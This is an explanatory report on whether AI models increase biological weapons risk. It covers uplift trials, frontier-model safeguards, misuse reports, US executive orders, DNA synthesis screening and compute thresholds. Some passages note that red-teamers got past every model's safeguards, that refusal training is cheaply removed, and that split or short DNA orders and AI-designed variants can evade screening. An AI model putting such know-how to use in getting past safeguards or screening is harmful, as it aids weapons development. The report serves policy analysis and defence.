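None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not save people time. The experts may have gained more because they had a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI noted that it could detect only very large effects with 100 participants, that nobody had to make anything, and that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. The company learned from the participants' searches that step-by-step instructions for quite dangerous agents were easier to find on the web than it had expected.

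Neither RAND nor OpenAI found a significant effect in its trial, but they described their results in nearly opposite ways. RAND wrote that planning an attack was beyond the models' abilities, while OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". Both descriptions are compatible with the data, because neither trial could distinguish a small benefit from no benefit.

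### The sceptics and their critics

Through 2024 the published evidence on balance favoured the sceptics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, had found no meaningful increase in risk from AI beyond existing sources of information as of late 2024. It cites a critical review of the research, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), for the same conclusion. Past attacks also gave the sceptics some support. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, about one in every 5,800 terrorist attacks in the database they used, and the median number of deaths was zero. If the obstacle has always been the difficulty of doing the work, better explanations from AI might change little.

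Those who took the warnings seriously had two replies. One was that the trials tested models that would soon be out of date. DailyAI quoted Christopher Mouton, who led RAND's trial, as saying that future models might close the gap even though the models of the time could not.

The other reply, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argued that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work. It described a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry for a bomb, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. If determined people can learn from written instructions, better instructions are dangerous. The bomb shows that this can happen in chemistry, but laboratory trials are needed to test whether it also holds for biology, where the materials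 are alive and die easily.

### What the models knew by 2025

The people who had pointed to the trend were soon proved right about models' knowledge. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 percent. The best models scored well below that in 2022. They first passed the experts at the beginning of 2024, about six months after Amodei testified, and by 2025 they were scoring up to 60 percent higher than the experts.

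The institute also asked what to do when an experiment goes wrong, which matters more for the argument about practical skill. Experts scored 44 percent on the biology version of these questions. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and the best models of 2025 scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts, which works out to a little over 80 percent.

In 2025, a separate group published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with web access averaged 22 percent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts. Gryphon's testers had needed a trained virologist for these kinds of questions in 2023.

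Better scores did not show what people could do with the models. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, described growing evidence that AI lowered some barriers to making weapons. It still called the real-world effect unclear, partly because governments and companies keep the most important evidence secret. Later researchers cite the report's 2026 edition, among other works, for the point that few people had studied whether high scores lead to better work in a real laboratory.

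### What novices could do with them

Later research made a comparison that was missing in 2023, between novices with AI and novices with only the web. It shows that AI can help novices a great deal with the parts of biology that consist of finding, understanding and writing things. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology experiment. The odds of writing a workable set were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for people with only the web (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). Odds compare successes with failures, so if 20 percent of the web group had succeeded, for example, this result would mean that 54 percent of the AI group did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several sets of computer-based tasks, where novices with AI often matched or beat experts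 and the models' safeguards did little to stop them.

Between June and August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants had goals but no instructions or teachers, and had to work out which materials they needed. The researchers chose tasks that together resemble making a virus, and used a harmless one. About half the participants had only the web, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters for dangerous requests turned off.

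Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The models helped much less with a task that involved analysing DNA sequences, because they often got the sequences wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

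There were signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

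The trial is good evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a novice into a competent virologist in two months. It is weaker evidence against a small or moderate effect, and it didn't test people with more time or the stronger models of 2026. It also partly supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than nine in ten participants failed, as sceptics would expect. But nine people with almost no experience completed the core tasks without a teacher, and five of them did it without AI.

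The UK AI Security Institute found its own laboratory studies more convincing. It reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the institute's summary gives no success rate for people without a model, and keener participants may have both asked more questions and been more likely to succeed anyway. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between use and success in their cell-growing task.

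### Safeguards and suspected misuse

The companies acted without waiting for laboratory proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a CBRN weapon. Anthropic says these protections include software that checks conversations as they happen, monitoring afterward, and tighter security for the model itself.

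OpenAI followed within weeks. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the "high" risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI then gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks, according to *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). OpenAI said it did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

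These decisions fell almost exactly in the period Amodei had named. They don't independently confirm his forecast, since he ran one of the two companies and both acted on what a model might do. Still, the decisions made the companies' products harder to use, and the new safeguards were an improvement. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a method that reliably got dangerous biological answers from the earlier model, and more than seven hours for the later one. They have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested.

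Open models, which anyone can download, are much harder to protect because users can easily remove their trained refusals and switch off any filters. According to the institute, the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025.

Evidence about real users began to appear in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and biology is one of its seven categories. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) quotes the company as saying that people had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic could not tell whether the work was legitimate, because the research behind a vaccine can also help someone engineer a pathogen. *Anthropic says it blocked possible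 efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) describes the users as scientists.

That detail matters because Amodei had warned about people who lack expertise. The cases show that people use chatbots for worrying biological work, but not that any of them wanted a weapon or that AI helped anyone get closer to making one. None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the company had added stronger limits on such research to its latest models.

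### Was "two to three years" right?

Amodei had warned that by some point between July 2025 and July 2026, AI without safeguards could fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

He was right about knowledge, and if anything too cautious, since models outperformed experts on the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions in early 2024. He was largely right about planning on paper, where novices with AI now do far better than novices with only the web. The laboratory results do not support the rest of his warning, at least for the models available when the period he forecast began. Those models still got DNA sequences wrong, so they had not filled in all the pieces, and novices still failed more than nine times in ten, which is not close to being able to carry out a large-scale attack. Models improved a great deal over the following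 year, so the mid-2025 trial does not show what novices could do with AI by the end of the period.

No large-scale biological attack using AI is publicly known. In August 2026, RAND still described one as a future danger and proposed nine ways to reduce the risk. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarised RAND's view of the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable. The absence of an attack does not refute Amodei's warning, because the leading companies added safeguards, but it does not show that the safeguards worked either, because such attacks were very rare before chatbots existed. Open models offer a partial test because people can use them without safeguards, and so far they have not led to a known attack.

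In July 2023, Amodei had sound evidence that models were learning dangerous biology quickly, but no measurement of how much they helped anyone. His date for mass access to biological weapons was an informed guess.

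## What did the White House ask for on biological weapons?

Four days before Amodei testified, Anthropic and six other companies had promised the White House to test their future models for biological dangers. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required some developers to report the results of such tests and told federal agencies to tighten checks on the sale of synthetic DNA. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. But he revived the plan for DNA checks within four months, and in November 2026 his administration issued a stricter version than Biden's.

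### The voluntary commitments

The seven companies that made the commitments on 21 July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Biology comes up three times in the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In the introduction, biological risks come first among those that companies should assess, ahead of cyber and societal risks. The headline of the first commitment, which is about red-teaming, has "bio" as its leading example of a national security concern. Below it are five topics to which the companies promised "significant attention":

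1. biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways a system could make it easier to design, acquire or use a weapon
2. cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
3. the effects of connecting systems to each other and to tools, including control of physical equipment
4. a model's capacity to copy itself
5. societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The first topic does not include nuclear weapons, and the White House did not explain why. Of the eight commitments the companies made, only the one containing this list mentions biological weapons. The other seven deal with matters such as protecting models from theft, labelling AI-generated pictures and studying bias.

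The promise to test applied only to generative models "overall more powerful" than any already released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so the companies did not have to run new biological tests on the chatbots people were already using. The wording would also have excluded most biological design tools, because a specialised model can be very good at designing proteins without being more powerful overall than GPT-4.

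The companies agreed to run tests, share information about dangers and publish reports, leaving out any findings too dangerous to disclose responsibly. They did not promise to hold back a model that did badly in the tests, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its commitments. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the companies said they intended to keep them until such rules were in place.

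In September the White House announced that eight more companies had joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Officials now described biosecurity and cybersecurity as among the most significant sources of AI risk, and said an executive order was coming.

### Which models the order covered

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power.

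Section 3(k) of the order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a general model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks. The first is making it substantially easier for "non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, so nuclear weapons were now included. The other two are enabling powerful cyber attacks and evading human control. The word "non-experts" matches Amodei's warning about amateurs, not Matheny's about hostile governments.

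A model can meet the definition even if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. People can remove this training for a few hundred dollars, Paul Scharre explained in CNAS's expert notes on the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). He also called all three examples "somewhat speculative", although the best models had shown early signs of such abilities.

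### Tests and reports

In section 4.1, Biden gave the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, until 26 July 2024 to plan its own tools for testing AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model could produce outputs that amount to nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy supplies. Biden also wanted the tools to work on models somewhat more capable than those that existed at the time. NIST had the same deadline to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the examples.

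Section 4.2(a) applied to companies directly. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. He told the Department of Commerce to require three kinds of information, within 90 days, from anyone developing a potential dual-use foundation model:

- plans for training the model, and how the company protects that work from attack
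- who holds the finished model's weights (its parameters, which anyone needs in order to run a copy) and how they guard them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company did about them

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a short list of subjects, starting with "biological weapons by non-state actors." The list was close to the one from July, but it left out bias and discrimination, as well as chemical and radiological weapons. For at least a few months, biological weapons were the only weapons of mass destruction named in the reporting rule.

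This rule had weaknesses. It covered tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for biology had no results to hand over. It also applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, although the threshold was much lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Scharre pointed out that companies did not need government approval to release a model, and that the order did not say what would happen if officials thought a company's safety measures were inadequate.

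Amodei had asked the Senate for tests that models would have to pass, and Altman had asked for licences. Biden gave the government a right to see test results. This was much less than either man wanted, but more than officials had in July, when they depended entirely on what companies chose to share.

### The six tasks in section 4.4

Section 4.4 is about CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Biden set six tasks in it:

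| Task | Agency in charge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assess how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and recommend rules for AI models | Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 |
| Hire the National Academies to study AI and biosecurity | Defense | 27 February 2024 |
| Write a framework for synthesis screening | White House OSTP | 27 April 2024 |
| Start work with industry on technical standards for screening | NIST | 27 April 2024 |
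| Require grant holders to buy from suppliers that screen | All agencies that fund life sciences | 180 days after the framework |
| Design stress tests for screening, then report every year | Homeland Security | 180 days after the framework |

Only the first task has anything to do with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other five are entirely about biology.

Biden wanted the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private bodies that advise the government, to study how AI could increase biological risks and how it could reduce them. He also asked whether it was dangerous to train AI on the government's own biological data, especially data about pathogens. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, noted that the government owns or helps fund some of the world's largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures. In section 4.7 Biden addressed the same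 worry more directly, telling agencies to review all their data for material that could help someone make CBRN weapons, including by training an AI system on it.

### How synthesis screening works

The last four tasks concern companies that make DNA and RNA to order. A scientist who needs a piece of DNA sends its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a supplier, which builds the molecule and mails it. Researchers do this routinely. But some viruses can be rebuilt from their DNA or RNA alone, so a careless supplier could send someone what they need to rebuild a dangerous one.

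OSTP published its framework for preventing this in April 2024. A supplier that followed it worked through each order in roughly this way:

1. The supplier checks who the customer is.
2. Software compares the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), it had to check every stretch of 200 letters within the order, so that a customer could not hide a dangerous piece inside a long harmless one.
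3. If the software finds a match, the supplier checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it, as a vaccine laboratory might. The supplier can skip this step if the matching piece is known to be harmless.
4. If the order still looks suspicious, the supplier reports it to the authorities.

The health department first recommended screening in 2010, long before ChatGPT. In an update, HHS (2023) advised suppliers to screen for more than the organisms on official lists of dangerous ones, and eventually for any sequence known to help cause disease. Most suppliers already screened voluntarily as members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Biden added financial pressure. Scientists with federal life sciences grants would have to buy from suppliers that screened, so a supplier that refused would lose those customers.

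Unlike measures aimed at AI models, DNA screening is useful however much or little chatbots help an attacker, who may need to buy DNA whether the plan came from a chatbot or a library. Since people knew so little in 2023 about how much chatbots helped, screening was the measure in the order most likely to prove useful.

Screening also has gaps. CSET warned that any list of dangerous sequences is likely to be incomplete, and that a skilled person could alter a sequence slightly to avoid a match. AI design tools could make this easier. Microsoft researchers later used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that the screening systems missed, and then patched the systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*.

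The bigger gap was that only buyers with federal funding, such as a university laboratory with a grant, had to use a supplier that screened orders. A lone attacker spending his own money could look for one that didn't. CSET thought only a law covering every supplier would stop him.

### Workers, privacy and everything else

Section 4.4 takes up about two pages of an order that runs to well over 20. Biden set out eight principles at the start, and biological weapons belong to only one of them, safety and security. Under that principle he named biotechnology first among the "most pressing security risks". The other seven principles are about:

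- innovation and competition
- workers
- civil rights
- consumers
- privacy
- the government's own use of AI
- American leadership abroad

Many of these came with specific demands. Biden told agencies to speed up visas for AI researchers, open at least four new research institutes and write guidance on whether someone can patent an invention made with AI. He asked for ways to detect AI-generated images and to stop AI systems producing child sexual abuse material. He wanted agencies to prevent a few dominant firms from using their control of chips, data and computing power against smaller rivals. He opposed uses of AI that bring workers excessive surveillance or worse jobs, and he supported collective bargaining. He also wrote that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" AI that deepens discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare.

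The order covered much more than biosecurity, but biology led its security section, which also contained the strongest demand on AI developers, the duty to report. CSET thought readers might be surprised to find rules about DNA in an order on AI, and took them as a sign that biological risk was a major concern for the White House. The mix of topics means that almost any group could find its own priority in the text. Biology stands out because Biden assigned it to several agencies, set fixed dates and included a way to change what scientists buy.

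### What the agencies delivered

Homeland Security finished its 24-page report in late April 2024, on schedule, but did not publish it until 21 June, according to MeriTalk. Biden had asked which types of models were dangerous and how the government should regulate or oversee them. Officials replied that the United States had no overarching legal framework for AI research, that companies approached safety in different ways, and that some companies lacked experts on chemical and biological threats.

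Most of their proposals were for guidance and shared standards. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes several of them:

- questions for testing chatbots, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses"
- rules for keeping some data about pathogens and toxins out of public databases that AI developers use for training
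- identity checks on people who use high-risk tools
- a standard way for outsiders to test models before release

These ideas are sensible, but officials left the hardest decisions to others, including which answers were too dangerous and which data to withhold. Nine months after AI companies had promised to test for biological risks, the government could not yet tell them how. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office responsible, told FedScoop that the companies all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

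OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April, the Monday after its deadline. In its announcement, OSTP called screening "an effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of biotechnology that uses AI. Suppliers only had to sign a yearly statement that they followed the rules. In September, OSTP gave federally funded scientists until April 2025 to comply, about six months longer than Biden had planned.

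The National Academies' study took the longest. Biden had set a deadline for contracting the study but not for finishing it, and the Academies published it in 2025, after he had left office.

### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office. That removed the legal basis for the reporting duty and for all unfinished agency tasks. The reports already written remained available, and the screening framework remained in place because OSTP had issued it as a separate policy.

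The framework did not last long in that form. Parts of it were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, on 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". The health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR) told scientists in a notice, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that agencies would revise or replace the framework.

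Trump kept Biden's aim for screening and some of his wording. In 2023 Biden had called for screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". The same phrase appears in the clause of Trump's order that EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, quoted when it advised the White House on the new version. Trump also kept the condition on federal funding, but moved screening from a policy on AI to one on dangerous laboratory research.

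That shift helps explain why screening survived and the reporting duty did not. Trump's officials came to power wanting fewer rules for AI developers, but they also believed that the coronavirus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and they wanted tighter control of risky experiments on pathogens. DNA checks served that second aim without adding rules for AI developers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds that both parties saw screening as a matter of national security and that suppliers supported a legal requirement.

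### The AI Action Plan and the staff cuts

Screening returned to AI policy in July 2025, when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* summarizes what the plan says on biology. The administration wanted every institution with federal research money to use suppliers that screen, and it wanted enforcement instead of suppliers' own promises. It also proposed that suppliers share data about suspicious customers. This would help against split orders, which no supplier can spot alone because the buyer gets harmless-looking fragments of a dangerous sequence from several companies and then joins them together.

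The plan also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, to test the most capable AI models for national security risks, including biological ones. The centre would work in partnership with developers, so the testing relied on cooperation, as it had in July 2023. Hopkins, whose institute had lobbied for several of these provisions, urged the centre to concentrate on dangers that could cause a pandemic. She argued that dozens of tests for lesser harms would be very expensive and could distract officials from the worst cases.

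Meanwhile the White House was losing the people who would do such work. A Washington Post investigation, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026, was based largely on interviews with four anonymous former officials. Three of them said that as many as 30 people worked on biological security in the White House at the end of Biden's term, and that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full-time. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. The White House removed all staff from its pandemic office, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026.

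A White House official did not answer the newspaper's questions about staffing but said the administration was strengthening Biden's screening policy. In the newspaper's paraphrase, the official called that policy inadequate and technically limited "despite the staff devoted to developing it". The criticism is partly fair, since Biden's framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. But Trump had ordered that a replacement be ready by August 2025, and it still had not appeared a year after that deadline. A shortage of experts is a likely reason, though the former officials who said so had an obvious interest in making that claim.

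### The 2026 order and the turn to cyber

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his main order on the most advanced models. Biden's 2023 definition of a dangerous model had listed CBRN weapons first and cyber attacks second. Under Trump's order, officials decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model" by testing its cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies may then voluntarily let the government examine a covered model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

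The research service lists nine tasks that Trump gave to agencies, including protecting military networks, hiring cybersecurity specialists and prosecuting criminals who use AI to break into computers. None of the nine is about biology. Taken literally, the test would miss a model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking. That may matter little for general models, which tend to improve at both, but it could matter for specialised biological models.

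Officials had a practical reason to put cyber first. That spring, a new generation of models had proved able to break into computer networks, which persuaded an administration that had resisted oversight of unreleased models to accept some oversight. The evidence on biology was less direct. In 2023, neither danger had been demonstrated as clearly, and a biological catastrophe had been easier to imagine than a cyber one.

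Biology remained part of federal policy but moved back to the agencies and documents that deal with laboratories. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research that also called for monitoring the dangers of AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quoted Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, as writing that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". Some scientists complained that the policy was vague and could hinder legitimate work.

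### The screening policy of November 2026

The replacement for Biden's framework finally came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares the two versions, and the new one is tougher in most respects:

| | Biden's framework, 2024 | Trump's policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
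| Length of DNA that suppliers check | Stretches of 200 letters at first | Every order of 50 letters or more |
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own signed statement | Screening systems that NIST has verified, with tests of suppliers |
| Benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified system has not approved |
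| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Scientists using federal life sciences money | The same group |

A scientist who breaks the rules can immediately lose federal funding and be ineligible for it for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against a whole university. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years.

Scientists gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the move from voluntary to verified checks was real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt, whose classroom exercise at MIT had helped raise the alarm in 2023, thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but worried that an attacker could still order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and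 assemble them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the machines already in laboratories, which the new rules do not cover, and to ways of altering a pathogen without synthetic DNA. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

Private companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from any supplier, a gap that CSET identified in 2023. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy also rests on presidential authority, like the order that Trump revoked, so a later president could withdraw it. Bills in both houses of Congress would address these problems, and NTI wants members to combine them into one law that covers every supplier.

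## Why did biological models get a threshold a thousand times lower?

Executive Order 14110 required AI developers to report to the government if they trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Section 4.2(b) set this threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models, but at 10²³ for those trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning mostly DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Both thresholds were temporary, until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions.

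An operation is a single step of arithmetic. AI researchers usually estimate the total for a training run with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is the unit a model reads. For a chatbot it is a word or part of a word, and for a biological model it is often one letter of DNA or one amino acid, the building block of proteins. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The computer does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

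A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs 60 billion operations per token, and crosses 10²³ operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters needs 6 trillion operations per token, and crosses 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens. In this example, the developer of the biological model has to report a model that is a hundred times smaller and trained on a tenth as many tokens.

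Even so, 10²³ operations was a lot of computation for a biological model. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the known protein sequences in the main public databases come to about 1.4 trillion amino acids. A developer would have to train the 10-billion-parameter model on all of them, and on some of them twice, before having to report it.

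### Smaller models with different dangers

The simplest argument for a lower threshold is that biological models were small. The largest one in 2023 used about as much compute as GPT-3, a language model from three years earlier. A single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed every existing biological model, and probably every one built for years afterward.

Biological sequence models also do a different job from chatbots. They learn in much the same way, but from sequences instead of text. Developers hide part of a sequence and train the model to predict what is missing. With enough examples, the model learns many of the patterns that evolution leaves in working genes and proteins. A scientist can then use it to estimate whether a mutation will break a protein, or to write a new sequence that might work.

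In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink argued that chatbots mainly lower the barriers to biological weapons, while design tools raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that skilled people could do. Some biologists think that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts, and a good enough design tool might help someone overcome it. Better design could also make biological weapons more attractive to governments. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops, and a more predictable weapon would remove that objection. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also warned NIST about a higher ceiling of harm. Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative, and noted that the tools of 2023 could design only proteins with fairly simple,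 single functions.

Safeguards differ too. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous question, but a sequence model's input is a string of letters that doesn't show the user's purpose. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that outside controls, such as limits on who can use a model, must provide most of the protection. Those controls stop working once a developer publishes the model's weights, and Epoch AI found that the great majority of developers of biological models did publish them. This is a good argument for telling the government about such models while they are still in training.

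### A poor match with the testimony

Most of the evidence officials saw in 2023 was about chatbots, including Anthropic's study, the exercise at MIT and Casagrande's box of test tubes. The order's wording about "non-experts" reflects the same concern, but a non-expert could do very little with a protein model in 2023. The lower threshold fits Matheny's warning about governments that design new pathogens much better than Amodei's about amateurs.

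The best-known misuse of a specialised tool involved a drug-design model that proposed toxic molecules in 2022. The biological threshold would also not have applied to that model, however much compute its developers had used, because it worked with chemicals.

The White House may still have been right to ask about biological models. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argued that they may pose greater risks than chatbots and had received less attention. But the evidence for greater risk was thin. In March 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* that its staff knew of no published test of how much such tools would help someone design a weapon. A duty to report is reasonable when so little is known, because it takes developers little effort and officials might learn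 something from it, but the same evidence would have been a weak basis for a ban or a licence.

### Which models were near the line?

In early 2024 Epoch AI published data on nearly a hundred biological sequence models. It singled out one, xTrimoPGLM-100B, as above the threshold. This protein model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the threshold. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese company, built it, so an American reporting rule was unlikely to apply to it. More than a dozen other models, including Meta's ESM2-15B, were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

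Larger models followed:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B (protein) | 2022 | 15 billion | Over 10²² | Below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (protein) | 2023 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²³ | 6 times |
| ESM3 (protein) | 2024 | 98 billion | Just over 10²⁴ | About 10 times |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | 2025 | 40 billion | About 2 × 10²⁴ | About 20 times |

The figure for ESM3 comes from its developers' announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, where they wrote that they believed nobody had used more compute on a biological model. The figure for Evo 2 comes from the formula, using the 40 billion parameters of its largest version and its training data of about nine trillion letters of DNA. Both figures are far below 10²⁶, by a factor of roughly 100 for ESM3 and 50 for Evo 2, so without a lower threshold for biological models neither developer would have had anything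 to report.

ESM3 came out in June 2024, while the order was in force, and Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked it. Commerce treats companies' reports under this law as confidential, so the public does not know whether anyone ever reported a biological model.

Epoch AI's early study also suggested that many more models would soon cross the threshold, because the compute behind biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a model ten times below the threshold would have a successor above it in about a year. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which drew on a later and larger dataset, described rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and then a notable slowdown. Epoch AI estimated that compute for the largest protein language models had grown about 3.7 times a year since mid-2021, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. At 3.7 times a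 year, tenfold growth takes about 21 months. The slowdown had already begun when Biden signed the order, but nobody had measured it yet.

### How the White House chose 10²³

No official explanation for the threshold is publicly known. The White House gave none in the order, and Commerce gave none when it proposed a permanent rule in 2024.

Officials may have set each threshold to exclude the models already in use in the United States and cover the next generation. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reported that no model had yet used 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 was probably within a factor of about five of that threshold. The biological threshold was also close to the largest models in its field, just above the American ones and below the Chinese one.

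It would also explain why the gap is exactly a thousandfold. The leading biological models used several hundred times less training compute than the leading chatbots, and a round power of ten is easy to write into a rule. On this account, the gap reflects the models' size rather than their danger. Nobody had shown that a biological model trained with 10²³ operations was as risky as a chatbot trained with 10²⁶.

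Critics also doubted the general threshold. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called it arbitrary. Paul Scharre of CNAS told Henshall that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to cover. Biden had given the Commerce Department the job of defining them, and officials could use a count of operations in the meantime.

### Did the definition cover biological models?

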